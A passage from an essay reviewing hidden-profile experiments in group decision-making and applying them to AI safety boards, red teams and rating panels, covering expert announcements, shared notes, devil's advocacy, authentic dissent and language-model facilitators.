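Researchers have run hidden-profile experiments with physicians, business executives and company board members, but none of those used a real AI safety panel. A company could run such an experiment using the file from an old release that the participants had not worked on. Some panels would receive the whole file, while in others each member would receive the common material and a few findings that no one else on the panel had.

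If the difference were as large as in 1985, about a dozen panels in each condition would probably be enough to detect it. Since a company usually has only one safety board, it would have to form temporary panels from its staff or work with other companies. For a fair test of the sceptics' view, the panels should be able to keep their papers, know one another's specialisms and have as much time as a real board. If the panels did as well with divided information as with the whole file, the sceptics would be right about panels of that kind.

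Such an experiment would still not show how often real boards face hidden profiles. To measure that, a company would need to give new reviewers the complete evidence from many past decisions, including releases that went well. If it looked only at failures, it would miss the times when one person's unspoken doubt turned out not to matter.

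## Whether roles, notes and set procedures bring out unshared facts

Psychologists have tried many ways of helping groups with hidden profiles. A remedy can get members to mention more unshared facts without getting more groups to choose correctly, and the reverse can also happen. Few of the remedies Nicholson reviewed improved both.

On average, groups share more information when their discussions are structured. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found a corrected correlation of .41 between structured discussion and information sharing (13 estimates, 688 groups), and .44 when they counted only unshared facts. But their definition of structure was broad, including both discussions in which experimenters merely told members to share what they knew and those with a format that made everyone take part. When experimenters tested such procedures one at a time, the results differed widely.

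### Announcing who knows what

One remedy is to tell the group which member has information about which subject. In *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) gave groups of three a murder mystery in which each member's version lacked some of the critical clues. In some groups, the experimenters announced who had extra information about each suspect. These groups mentioned more of the unshared clues and were more likely to name the right suspect. Telling members privately that they would receive extra information about a particular suspect did not have these benefits.

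Unlike a private notice to one reviewer, an announcement also tells her colleagues whom to ask. Suppose one of the four reviewers has a 33 per cent chance of raising her objection unprompted. If her three colleagues know what she has been testing and each has a 20 per cent chance of asking about it, the chance that the objection comes up rises to 1 − 0.67 × 0.8³, or about 66 per cent.

Announcing members' expertise may also make colleagues readier to believe a fact that nobody else can confirm. Stewart and Stasser (1995), in *Expert Role Assignment and Information Sampling During Collective Recall and Decision-Making*, found that when groups had assigned experts, more of the unshared facts they mentioned were kept in their joint written record. Members of these groups were also more likely to recognise those facts correctly afterwards. According to Nicholson, groups with assigned experts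 recalled 42 per cent of their unshared information, compared with 26 per cent in groups without them. A review published by the Association for Psychological Science suggests that recognised experts have less need to win respect by repeating familiar facts.

The effect was smaller in an experiment by Stasser, Vaughan and Stewart (2000), which Nicholson also describes. Groups of three discussed candidates for student council president, and announcing the experts raised the proportion of unshared facts the groups recalled from 29 to 34 per cent. Telling experts privately about their expertise helped somewhat here, because it gave them time to prepare and helped them get their facts accepted. The three candidates were equally attractive, so the experiment could not show whether announcing experts improves decisions, and the evidence that it does comes from the murder mystery.

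How many people know who the expert is seems to matter. Researchers writing for Social Science Space gave one member of each group more information than the rest and varied how many colleagues knew this beforehand. Groups discussed unique information much more thoroughly when a majority knew, so telling only the chair who the expert is may not be enough.

Making one member the decision maker and the others advisers may also increase attention to unique information, according to the National Communication Association's *Why Can't Groups Focus on New Information?* (2009). OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a similar arrangement, in which the chair makes any final decision the group needs.

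The announcements in these experiments were accurate because the experimenters had handed out the facts. An organiser of the four reviewers' meeting could announce that one of them had tested the chatbot in Swahili and another knew the monitoring software, but would have no reason to name anyone as the expert on leaked addresses. Announcing what each member has read or tested, instead of her job title, may therefore help. Colleagues have a better idea of what to ask if they hear "she read last month's customer complaints" than if they hear "she is a product manager".

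### Notes and papers in the room

Letting members keep their papers during discussion helps them remember facts but doesn't make them speak up. Groups studied by Lightle and colleagues chose correctly in all 12 elections when they had their information sheets, but other groups with their information in front of them have done much worse.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, members could see their own facts on screen throughout the discussion, yet only 31 per cent of 70 groups without other help chose correctly. Members also kept their information in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), where 33 per cent of 46 unaided groups chose correctly. On average, these 46 groups mentioned 1.7 of the six private facts about the best candidate. Forgetting can't explain why most of those facts never came up, since members could reread them at any time.

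Lightle and colleagues' sheets may have worked so well because the students also had a checklist showing what to ask about and how to add up the answers.

Hollingshead (1993), in *Information, Influence and Technology in Group Decision-Making*, asked groups of three to find the best company to invest in. Some groups had access to their information, while others relied on memory. The groups generally failed to find the best company, but they were more likely to consider it if at least one member had preferred it from the start or if they had to rank all the companies. Hollingshead does not list access to the information among the things that helped.

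Writing notes just before a discussion can even do harm. In *Overcoming Groupthink Bias with Groupware*, Boyle, Wolfe and Kimble (1997) asked groups of four, mostly undergraduates, to rank three companies bidding to build an intelligence-gathering system. The best bid met eight of ten equally weighted criteria, but each member learned of only two of those eight, along with both of the criteria it failed. Members studied their information for 20 minutes, then returned it. Some groups started talking immediately, while in others members first privately wrote down what they remembered. The researchers also tested a computer display that combined everyone's entries and showed them on the wall.

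| Procedure | Groups that ranked the best bid first | Average decision time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Talked immediately | 9 of 11 | 16.3 |
| Wrote privately, then talked | 2 of 9 | 10.8 |
| Made private entries, saw them combined on the display, then talked | 7 of 8 | 8.4 |
| Talked while filling in the display | 7 of 9 | 8.4 |
| Every member had all the facts | 11 of 11 | 7.1 |

Private writing should have helped members remember, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the harm. Boyle and colleagues think the writing strengthened members' existing biases. In recordings of these meetings, members focused on shared information. When somebody did raise an unshared fact, the group did not work out what it implied.

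Combining the private notes on the display seems to have prevented this. Members no longer had to decide whether a fact was worth interrupting for, and they could see the case for the best bid before anyone argued for another. The display also counted the criteria for them, which would be harder if the facts differed in importance.

The experiment was small, and the groups that simply talked did unusually well for a hidden profile. They had the advantage of being told that there was a correct answer and that each member might have unique information, and they could talk for as long as they liked. All the groups had also practised on a simple problem about buying a car, in which combining everyone's information revealed the answer. This practice may have given members a shared understanding of the task before they began.

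Typing instead of talking may help people share what only they know. In *A meta-analytic investigation of virtuality and information sharing in teams*, Mesmer-Magnus, DeChurch and colleagues (2011) combined 94 studies and found that teams shared more unique information when they communicated through technology, but were less open overall. A little virtual communication improved information sharing, while a lot hindered it. A review panel might therefore collect facts in writing and then meet to discuss them.

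### Changing the order or the question

Asking members to share facts before preferences has had mixed results. In the 1989 experiment by Stasser, Taylor and Hanna, the instruction raised the proportion of unshared facts that groups of six mentioned from 13 to 23 per cent, according to Nicholson. It also raised the proportion of shared facts from 45 to 67 per cent. Mennecke (1997) gave a similar instruction to groups that met through a computer system. These groups mentioned more of both kinds of fact but did not make better decisions.

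These results are less encouraging than those of Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's face-to-face experiment, in which groups that exchanged facts first did much better than groups that began by exchanging preferences. The choice of comparison group may explain part of the difference, since the comparison groups in the 1989 and 1997 studies could talk however they liked.

Ranking all the options makes it harder to ignore an unpopular one. Hollingshead found that face-to-face groups were most likely to discover the best investment when they had to rank every company. According to Nicholson's account of Hollingshead's 1996 paper, these groups also exchanged more information about unpopular options. Groups that met by computer did not benefit from ranking. A safety board could rank immediate release, limited release and delay, which would at least require members to consider the case for delay.

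Groups also share information differently when they believe a question has a correct answer. Galinsky and Kray's *From Thinking About What Might Have Been to Sharing What We Know* describes how Stasser and Stewart (1992) presented a task either as a problem to solve or as a matter of judgement, and groups given a problem to solve shared information in a more balanced way. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found a corrected correlation of .45 between sharing and how clearly members could demonstrate the right answer, based on only five estimates.

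A safety board can't honestly tell its members that the evidence will prove whether a release is safe, but it could begin with smaller questions that have answers, such as how often the chatbot complied with harmful requests in Swahili.

### An exercise about what might have been

Galinsky and Kray tested another remedy, counterfactual priming, which means getting people to imagine how events might have turned out differently. Groups of three MBA students first did a short "team building exercise". Some groups read about Sue, who changes seats at a concert shortly before her old seat wins a prize, and listed what she might be thinking. Others read a version in which she stays in her seat and another seat wins. The groups then discussed an unrelated murder mystery.

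In the first experiment, 66 per cent of the groups that had read about the near miss named the right suspect, compared with 23 per cent of the others. In the second experiment, Sue won in the story because she had changed seats, and the figures were 70 and 27 per cent. Across both experiments, these percentages correspond to 17 of 25 groups against 6 of 24. The groups that had read about changing seats also discussed more of the six unshared clues, averaging 4.1 against 3.2 in the first experiment and 3.8 against 2.6 in the second.

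The count of clues is less reliable than a recording would be, because Galinsky and Kray asked members afterwards which clues they had discussed and counted a clue only if all three selected it. The higher count could therefore reflect greater attention to the clues as well as more discussion of them. The short story about concert seats nearly tripled the success rate, but the study had only 49 groups, and the effect needs testing on many more before a board relies on it.

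Nicholson reports good results from a related exercise based on the premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. The four reviewers could imagine that the chatbot had caused a scandal six months after release. That scenario would be closer to their task than a story about a concert and would give each of them a reason to mention the problem she knew about.

### Training, accountability and leadership

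Some sensible-sounding remedies have not improved decisions. Nicholson describes how Larson, Foster-Fishman and Keys trained groups in 1994. Members planned how they would decide, watched a video, and learned to avoid settling too early, changing their minds uncritically or ignoring important information. The groups discussed more information, but still chose the candidate most members had preferred beforehand. However, the candidates were about equally attractive, so there was little room for a better choice.

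In Stewart, Billings and Stasser (1998), groups whose members had to answer for their decision focused less on unshared information than other groups did, the opposite of the intended effect. The experimenters told each of these members that they would have to discuss the decision with a three-person panel and that the meeting would be recorded. They later suggested that these instructions may have made members anxious. A company that wants its safety board to be accountable might do better to explain the board's reasoning as a whole than to question members one by one.

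Help may work better during a discussion than before it. Nicholson reports that Fisher (2017) found that intervening while groups were working improved both the exchange of critical information and the quality of decisions more. The discussions lasted longer, and members spent less time discussing their preferences.

A chair is well placed to intervene in this way. Larson and colleagues observed that leaders of physician teams repeated more unshared information as time went on, but this doesn't show that telling a chair to do so would improve decisions. Status and experience may matter too. Wittenbaum (2000) found that members with experience of a task mentioned shared and unshared facts equally often, while inexperienced members favoured shared ones. An experienced chair may therefore find it easier to raise unshared facts, but inexperienced testers may still need an invitation to speak.

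Bringing members in one at a time gives each newcomer a chance to be heard. In an experiment reported in *Extending the stepladder technique* (Rogelberg and O'Connor, 1998), two people talked for seven minutes before a third joined them for another seven, and then a fourth. These groups ranked 12 items by their importance for surviving a plane crash in winter. Their rankings were better than those of ordinary groups and better than the ones their most expert members had produced alone. The task was not a hidden profile, so the experiment does not show whether newcomers would bring out unshared facts.

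Combining several remedies may work better than using one alone. In *Development and testing of an intervention to improve group decision-making effectiveness*, Donovan tested a combination on 44 groups of four students playing film studio managers. Groups that received it shared more unique information and made better decisions. Donovan tested the combination only as a whole, so the result doesn't show which parts a panel would need.

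### AI facilitators

An AI facilitator is a language model that reads a group's discussion and adds messages to help the group work. It can track who has spoken, which is hard for a human chair when several people are typing at once.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* tested this on 281 groups of five, who had ten minutes to choose one of three imaginary cities for a sporting event. Each member's facts favoured the same wrong city. Each group had no help, a single reminder to share information, a human facilitator or an AI facilitator. The human facilitators were other participants without special training. The AI facilitator was GPT-4o, which sent a message every 90 seconds. Neither kind of facilitator knew anything about the cities.

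GPT-4o helped groups mention 2.9 more facts out of 30, counting both shared and unshared facts. It did this mainly by getting quiet members to contribute. It addressed particular members in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for the human facilitators. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of the groups it helped, compared with 39 per cent of groups without help.

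The decisions did not improve. Of the groups with GPT-4o, 23 per cent chose the best city, compared with 31 per cent of the groups without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither the reminder nor the human facilitator had a significant effect on the number of facts or on the decisions.

Many groups mentioned enough facts to choose correctly. If they had counted the good and bad points raised, 60 per cent of the groups without help and 63 per cent of those with GPT-4o would have chosen the best city. This suggests that many groups failed because of how members weighed the facts. Their choices followed information about the city everyone had first favoured more closely than information about the other two.

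Córdova and colleagues had better results with GPT-5, a later model, in a study of 138 groups of three. The groups chose among three candidates for a university post and knew that the best was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. After each new message, GPT-5 judged whether it would help to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for another candidate. It sent the same messages to everyone in some groups and wrote to each member privately in others. In each condition, 26 of 46 groups chose correctly, compared with 15 of 46 without help.

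More sharing can't fully explain this. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, significantly more than the 1.7 mentioned by groups without help. Groups with private messages mentioned 1.9, not significantly more than groups without help, yet they chose correctly as often as groups with a shared facilitator.

Part of the improvement came from getting members to agree. Córdova and colleagues counted a decision as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Their odds ratios imply that, of the 46 groups in each condition, 23 voted unanimously without help, 37 with private messages and 38 with a shared facilitator. By these counts, the proportion of unanimous groups that chose correctly was similar in all three conditions, at 65, 70 and 68 per cent.

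With GPT-5's help, 14 or 15 more groups were unanimous, and 11 more were both unanimous and correct, so GPT-5 does not seem to have simply pushed groups to agree on any candidate. But a board that decides by majority might gain less than these results suggest, because some of the split groups may have had a majority for the best candidate.

The task was also easier than choosing a city. Each member's information favoured a different candidate, so with three members and three candidates, one member presumably favoured the best candidate from the start. The four reviewers all lean towards release, so they are more like the groups choosing a city.

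Participants rated the shared facilitator more favourably than the private one, and some disliked that GPT-5 told each member something different. For a safety board, shared messages would also make it easier to notice if a summary had left out an objection. The board would need to consider which model it used, since a model summarising evidence about its own release, or the release of a closely related model, could influence the decision. Córdova and colleagues' facilitator didn't need the candidates' files, but it read everything members typed, so confidential findings would still reach it.

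### The remedies compared

In the table, "no clear change" means any difference could be due to chance. If an outcome has no figure or result, the evidence described above doesn't settle it.

| Remedy | Unshared facts mentioned | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing experts, murder mystery (Stasser and colleagues) | More | More |
| Private notice only, same mystery | No clear change | No clear change |
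| Announcing experts, 1995 recall and decision tasks (Stewart and Stasser) | 42% against 26% | |
| Announcing experts, student council candidates (2000) | 34% against 29% | No best candidate |
| Private notes before discussion (Boyle and colleagues) | | 2 of 9 groups against 9 of 11 |
| Private notes combined on a display, compared with private notes alone | | 7 of 8 groups against 2 of 9 |
| Facts before preferences, groups of six (1989) | 23% against 13% | |
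| Facts before preferences, by computer (1997) | More | No improvement |
| Ranking all options face to face (Hollingshead) | More about unpopular options | More |
| Counterfactual priming (Galinsky and Kray) | 4.1 against 3.2 and 3.8 against 2.6, out of 6 | 17 of 25 groups against 6 of 24 |
| Training (1994) | More | No clearly best candidate |
| Individual accountability (1998) | Less focus on them | |
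| One reminder to share (*Bringing Everyone to the Table*) | No clear change in all facts | 21% against 31%, no clear change |
| Untrained human facilitator, same task | No clear change in all facts | 30% against 31%, no clear change |
| GPT-4o facilitator, same task | 2.9 more facts of any kind, out of 30 | 23% against 31%, no clear change |
| Shared GPT-5 facilitator (Córdova and colleagues) | 2.3 against 1.7, out of 6 | 26 of 46 groups against 15 of 46 |
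| Private GPT-5 messages, same task | 1.9 against 1.7, no clear change | 26 of 46 groups against 15 of 46 |

### One procedure and what it costs

The four reviewers could combine private notes with a ranking. Each would list the relevant facts without saying which option she preferred, and an assistant would merge the lists before anyone spoke. The times below are invented but plausible for a short meeting.

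| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Each reviewer privately lists every fact for or against release | 10 |
| The assistant merges the lists and removes duplicates | 5 |
| The group discusses each of the four objections for five minutes | 20 |
| The group checks the three favourable facts, at a minute each | 3 |
| Each reviewer privately ranks release, limited release and delay, and the group then discusses the rankings | 12 |

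The meeting would take 50 minutes, or three hours and 20 minutes of staff time for the four reviewers. If each reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of writing down her objection, at least three of the four objections will reach the list in 95 per cent of meetings. In an open discussion where each objection has a 33 per cent chance of coming up, at least three will come up in only 11 per cent of meetings.

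Merging the lists also shows which facts are unshared. Nicholson doubts that real groups could use experimental methods that visually highlight such facts. But if only one reviewer has written down a fact, the assistant can put it near the top of the list without knowing beforehand that it was unshared. The assistant should probably leave out how many people reported each fact, because members might treat a fact that four people knew as four pieces of evidence.

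The procedure can't recover an objection that a reviewer decides not to write down, and it doesn't show how serious a leaked address is. But it may not always make meetings longer. Groups in Boyle and colleagues' study took about half as long to decide with the display as when they only talked, but their facts were short answers about whether a bid met a criterion, which take less time to discuss than a possible fault in a chatbot.

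Discussion time grows quickly with the size of the board. If nine members each listed five facts that only they knew and the same ten that everyone knew, discussing the merged list at the same pace would take nearly four hours. The board could save time by asking members to comment on the list in writing and meeting only about the facts they disputed or did not understand, though somebody would still have to read all 45 unshared facts before the meeting.

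## Whether assigned dissent works as well as real disagreement

Even a complete list of objections may change little if everyone at the meeting already wants the same thing. To guard against this, an organiser can choose members who disagree, which produces authentic dissent, or assign someone to object, which produces assigned dissent. Assigning someone is easier because it works even when the panel's members are already fixed, and companies do something similar when they hire a red team. Most of the evidence favours authentic dissent, but only some of it comes from hidden-profile experiments.

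### Groups that disagreed before they met

In 1985, Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, but the groups they set up to disagree did no better than the rest. Later researchers calculated that at most 15 of the 57 groups in that experiment began with the intended preferences, so it was a weak test. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, avoided the problem by finding out what people preferred before putting them into groups.

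Their participants, students in Munich, read about four applicants for a job as an airline pilot. The best applicant, C, had seven good points and three bad, while the others each had four good and six bad. But each student's sheet listed only six points per applicant, with three good and three bad for C, and four good and two bad for each rival. The students memorised their sheets, privately marked a choice and handed everything back. The experimenters then formed groups of three, some whose members had made the same choice and some whose members had not. They told every group that one applicant was clearly the best and that the decision had to be unanimous, and they set no time limit.

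| Members before discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| Had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All favoured the same wrong applicant | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one favoured C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

The evidence that disagreement helps even when every member is wrong rests on few groups. If one more of the 28 groups that agreed had chosen C, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. The benefit of having one member who favoured C is much clearer, but the experimenters could not choose that member at random. Students who preferred C despite a misleading sheet may have differed from the others in ways that also helped their groups.

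It made no difference to the decisions whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three favoured different applicants. Where one student favoured C and the other two agreed on somebody else, 65 per cent of groups chose C, although a majority vote would always have chosen the other applicant.

### Why it helps when everybody is wrong

On average, groups that agreed from the start talked for 15 minutes and brought up 54 per cent of their facts, while groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes and brought up 71 per cent. The groups that disagreed also repeated each fact about twice as often. One of the groups that agreed exchanged preferences and stopped without mentioning any facts, and four mentioned nothing about C.

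The way the experimenters distributed the facts may have added to the benefit. All the bad points of the three weaker applicants were unshared, so a student arguing against a colleague's favourite had good reason to mention facts the colleague lacked. Something similar could happen among the four reviewers. Suppose the evidence as a whole favours holding the chatbot back, but three of them want to release it to everyone and the fourth, the only one who has tested it in Swahili, wants to release it in English only. All four are wrong, but the fourth can hardly defend her position without mentioning her Swahili tests.

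Disagreement also made the discussions less one-sided. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues scored each group from 0 to 1 on how much its members favoured shared facts over unshared ones when repeating information, with 0.5 meaning no bias. Groups that agreed averaged 0.64 and groups that disagreed averaged 0.54. On a similar score for repeating facts that suited the speaker's own preference, the averages were 0.65 and 0.54. Groups that disagreed also mentioned more facts, both shared and unshared, but the bias towards shared facts in first mentions hardly changed, probably because nobody can tell that a fact is unshared until someone mentions it.

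The length and thoroughness of discussion seem to have mattered more than its balance. In the statistical analysis, talking more about C accounted for nearly all of the advantage of groups that disagreed. Their longer and fuller discussions accounted for all of this extra talk about C. Reduced bias on its own accounted for only about a quarter of it, and for nothing more once the analysis included both. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues still think that reducing bias is necessary, because other experimenters have got groups to discuss more without improving their decisions. The analysis can't settle the matter, since groups that were already starting to favour C would also have talked about it more.

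A member who favoured C helped more directly, by keeping C in the discussion. Groups with such a member brought up 77 per cent of the facts about C. Groups that disagreed but had no one favouring C brought up 58 per cent, and groups that agreed brought up 46 per cent. The groups with a member who favoured C didn't talk for significantly longer than the other groups that disagreed.

### When the person who is right gives in

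A lone dissenter may not hold out. In a 2018 experiment at an American university, groups of four discussed which of three companies was the best investment. One member had all 95 facts, which favoured company A, and the other three had partial information that favoured company B. Nobody, including the fully informed member, knew that one person had more information. Because that person could see the answer alone, the task was not strictly a hidden profile and should have been easier.

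The analysis covered the 50 groups in which the informed member favoured A and the others did not. After up to 15 minutes of discussion, the groups or their members stated how likely each company was to be the best. They gave A an average probability of 30 per cent, slightly less than if they had thought all three companies equally likely to be the best.

Informed members were most likely to give in when each member decided separately and was paid for accuracy. None of them argued against A in the first half of the discussion. In the second half, 29 per cent of the words in their arguments were against A, compared with 1 per cent among members who also decided separately but received a fixed payment. Paying for accuracy lowered the average probability these groups gave to A from 37 to 23 per cent. People who badly want to be right and hear few facts from their colleagues may conclude that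 three people who agree must know something they don't.

When groups had to make a joint decision, those paid for accuracy mentioned 15 of the 29 facts that only the informed member had, compared with 6 for those paid a fixed amount. Paying for accuracy still did not improve the decisions.

Informed members could explain the case for A, but they had a much harder time persuading three colleagues than one. The experimenters also ran a few pairs, each with one informed and one partly informed member. Five of the six pairs that began with the expected disagreement ended up rating A the most likely. The Munich groups may have succeeded more often because the students who favoured C had only two colleagues to persuade, 40 facts to consider instead of 95, and no time limit.

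### Objecting on instruction

In devil's advocacy, someone criticises whatever the group favours. In dialectical inquiry, people argue for opposing plans, or from opposing assumptions, before the group decides. Both have a good record. Greitemeyer and colleagues cite a 1990 meta-analysis by Schwenk as evidence that such techniques improve group decisions. Valacich and Schwenk write that both did better in past research than expert-based approaches without conflict.

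That record may not apply to hidden profiles. As Greitemeyer and colleagues point out, members in those studies usually all received the same information, so they had nothing to pool. The techniques may have worked by making each person think harder about facts they already had. People working alone also decide better after reading a critique, which supports this explanation.

*Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) tested devil's advocacy on a murder mystery in which group members had different information. The researchers asked one member to question assumptions, probe the group's reasoning and encourage people to think differently (Roberto, 2012). Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal friction, which the researchers thought could make a decision harder to carry out. The researchers recommended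 the technique only for teams used to constructive criticism, and warned that it might help less when members' own facts point more strongly to the wrong answer.

In 2006, Greitemeyer and colleagues tested an advocacy procedure in which each of three group members argued for a different option for three minutes. Members then exchanged roles until everyone had argued for all three options, and a four-minute free discussion followed. Fourteen groups used the procedure on four decisions in a row, and another 14 discussed the same decisions freely. The first three decisions were hidden profiles, in which members had to pool their facts to identify the best option. In the fourth, each member's own facts already favoured the best option.

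Across the four decisions, groups using the procedure mentioned 44 per cent of their unshared facts, compared with 38 per cent in the other groups. Their share rose with practice, from 37 per cent in the first decision to 49 per cent in the last. Their decisions did not improve significantly. All 28 groups together solved only 7 per cent of the hidden profiles, and only when at least one member had favoured the best option from the start. In 76 per cent of the hidden-profile discussions, all three members started out favouring the same wrong option.

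With so few groups, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit. It still gives little reason to think that arguing for each option in turn can replace having a member who prefers one. Under the procedure, nobody had to defend any option for more than three minutes, and everyone knew the arguments were part of an exercise. A Munich student who favoured C, by contrast, could keep returning to C until the group agreed. The Munich groups that disagreed also talked for about twice as long, so the extra time may explain some of the difference between the experiments.

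### The same argument from someone who means it

Real dissenters might have more effect than assigned ones because they argue better or know more. To rule this out, the psychologist Nemeth kept the arguments the same and changed only the reason for making them. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes the experiment. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case, and each learned that two other people agreed with her that it should be low. In some conditions, a third person argued for high compensation, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. All the messages were in fact prepared in advance. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

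The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for the view they already held, possibly because nobody knew what he really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real view was unknown, one known to disagree with the position he argued for, and one known to agree with it. This time they measured the number and quality of solutions people proposed. The authentic dissenter had a better effect than all three devil's advocates, including the one who believed what he was saying.

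In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that someone who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, and that it is impossible to argue properly with someone who is pretending. She also said that challenging a unanimous majority frees people to think for themselves, even when the challenger is wrong. The Munich results for groups in which everyone was wrong are consistent with that.

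These experiments show how people respond to a dissenter, but participants only had to list thoughts or solutions. A panel with a hidden profile must also combine its members' separate facts to find the best option. The experiments also kept the arguments identical, which removes a real dissenter's most likely advantage on a panel, new information. A reviewer who opposes release probably does so because of something she has seen, while a colleague assigned the role by lot may have nothing new to report.

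Evidence from working adults supports the same conclusion. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all the members preferred the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. The experimenters then measured how strongly the groups favoured information supporting the option they already preferred when they searched for more. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, apparently in part because it made the groups less confident. The comparison is unusually direct, but it covers the search for new information, not the quality of the final decision.

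### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model has no career or workplace friendships to lose by objecting, which makes it an attractive choice as an assigned dissenter. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested a model used this way with 48 people in 12 groups, each with three members in senior roles and one in a junior role. The model's counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible, and members were more satisfied with both the discussion and its outcome.

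*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with one in which the model could also pass on the junior member's objections. The study assigned 96 people to 24 groups of the same kind, with tasks such as choosing whom to promote to team leader. The model added a message after every eight turns, usually a question that challenged the majority. In the second version, the junior member could send the model an objection privately, and the model reworded it and posted it as its own. The model kept posting other counterarguments too, so the senior members could not tell which messages came from their colleague.

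Junior members participated more when they could use the private channel, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. Lee and colleagues warn that passing on people's objections in this way may obscure real dissent or lead others to discount it. The danger seems greater in a hidden profile. If the model told the four reviewers that the chatbot might give out someone's address, they could easily mistake this for a general worry about chatbots, even though one of them had read an actual complaint.

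Both studies measured how people experienced the discussion, and neither was designed to show whether groups decided better. Córdova and colleagues did measure decisions, and found that groups chose correctly more often with GPT-5's help. GPT-5 played devil's advocate when members were agreeing quickly without considering alternatives, and most participants saw at least one such message. But almost all of them also saw summaries, and some received reminders to contribute, so the study can't show which kind of message helped.

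There is some reason to doubt that the opposition was the cause. Groups with GPT-5's help sent nearly 60 per cent more messages agreeing on a choice than groups without it, after adjusting for how much they talked. These groups probably already had plenty of disagreement, because each member's facts favoured a different candidate. In Munich, 59 per cent of groups in that position succeeded without a facilitator, but they had to reach a unanimous decision. Half of Córdova and colleagues' groups without help finished with a split vote, and disagreement may help less when members can leave it unresolved.

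### What this means for a red team

None of these experiments involved an AI red team, which looks for new information, whereas a devil's advocate usually works with the same information as everyone else. If a tester finds a prompt that makes the chatbot reveal a customer's address, anyone can run the prompt again, so it hardly matters whether she is alarmed by the result or was only doing her job. Nemeth's results give no reason to discount such a finding, since her dissenters never brought facts that the devil's advocates lacked.

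Listeners can more easily dismiss an objection that contains no new fact, and sometimes they are right to do so. Suppose one release in 20 is unsafe. If the red team objects to 90 per cent of unsafe releases and 80 per cent of safe ones, its objection raises the chance that a release is unsafe only from 5 to about 6 per cent. If a board member objects to 60 per cent of unsafe releases and 5 per cent of safe ones, her objection raises it to about 39 per cent. The board learns more from her because she seldom objects to safe releases, although she misses more unsafe ones than the red team does.

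A company that rewards its red team just for objecting makes each objection less informative. The team can counter this by stating which faults it thinks should stop a release and by saying when it would accept one. Decision makers could then compare its past judgements with what happened after each launch.

A red teamer who comes to think a model is dangerous after spending a week with it is a real dissenter, but her job title may still lead colleagues to assume she is playing a part. Similarly, in Nemeth's experiment, a devil's advocate who was known to believe his own argument still had less effect than an ordinary dissenter. The comparison is imperfect because he had not gathered any evidence himself.

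Red teamers may also be missing from the discussion. The people who decide usually receive a written report, whereas the benefits of disagreement in Munich came with long arguments among people who had to decide together. A board can read a report, agree that it is worrying and move on. If the tester attends, members can ask how easily she got the chatbot to misbehave, and she can correct them if they misunderstand the answer.

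It would probably help if the board regarded her as an expert. In two experiments with a murder mystery, minorities had more influence on the majority's private judgements when the majority thought of them as experts. They also changed their own judgements less. But the groups' public decisions were no more accurate, so a board might learn something from a private vote after the discussion, in addition to a joint decision.

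### Choosing members or appointing an objector

An organiser who wants authentic dissent needs to know what people think before choosing the panel. She could give a dozen possible reviewers part of the evidence, ask each for a private leaning, and choose some who differ. When Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried out their misleading sheets on 83 students, only 9 chose the best applicant. At that rate, a random panel of three would have a 29 per cent chance of including somebody who favoured the right option, and a pool of twelve would have a 75 per cent chance. The organiser won't know which of the dissenters is right, but the Munich results suggest that even a mistaken dissenter can help.

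People tend to stick to an early choice, which is a drawback of asking for leanings in advance. But the Munich students had all made an early choice, and those who disagreed still did better than those who agreed. The organiser can also keep the answers private, so that learning what the others prefer doesn't make anyone less attentive to the facts. She does need to make sure members voice their disagreement. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recommend a leader who invites views instead of directing the group, and they prefer panels with several different opinions to those with one dissenter, who may find it harder to speak.

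Choosing members this way suits a temporary panel that meets about one release. A standing safety board decides on many releases, and someone who disagrees about one may agree about the next. Picking a person known for opposing releases would not solve this, since colleagues could discount her objections for the same reason they might discount a red team's.

For a standing board whose members all favour release, an appointed objector is probably better than none, provided she has doubts or evidence to draw on. The board could appoint the member with the most doubts and give her the testers' raw notes, two days with the chatbot, and permission to change her mind. If she finds nothing worrying, she should be free to say so instead of inventing an objection.

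## Whether ratings should be combined without discussion

Most raters of AI outputs label answers alone, so they have no colleague to object to and can't pool what they know. There are good reasons for having them work this way.

### The case for keeping raters apart

A majority is more reliable than its members if each member is right more often than wrong and their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of five raters has an 80 per cent chance of labelling an answer correctly. The chance that at least three of them are right is

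0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 94 per cent.

With eleven such raters it is about 99 per cent. Discussion can undo this by spreading mistakes. If a confident rater speaks first and the others follow her, five labels contain little more information than one. Even a rater who is right may defer to the others, as some of the fully informed members did in the investment experiment.

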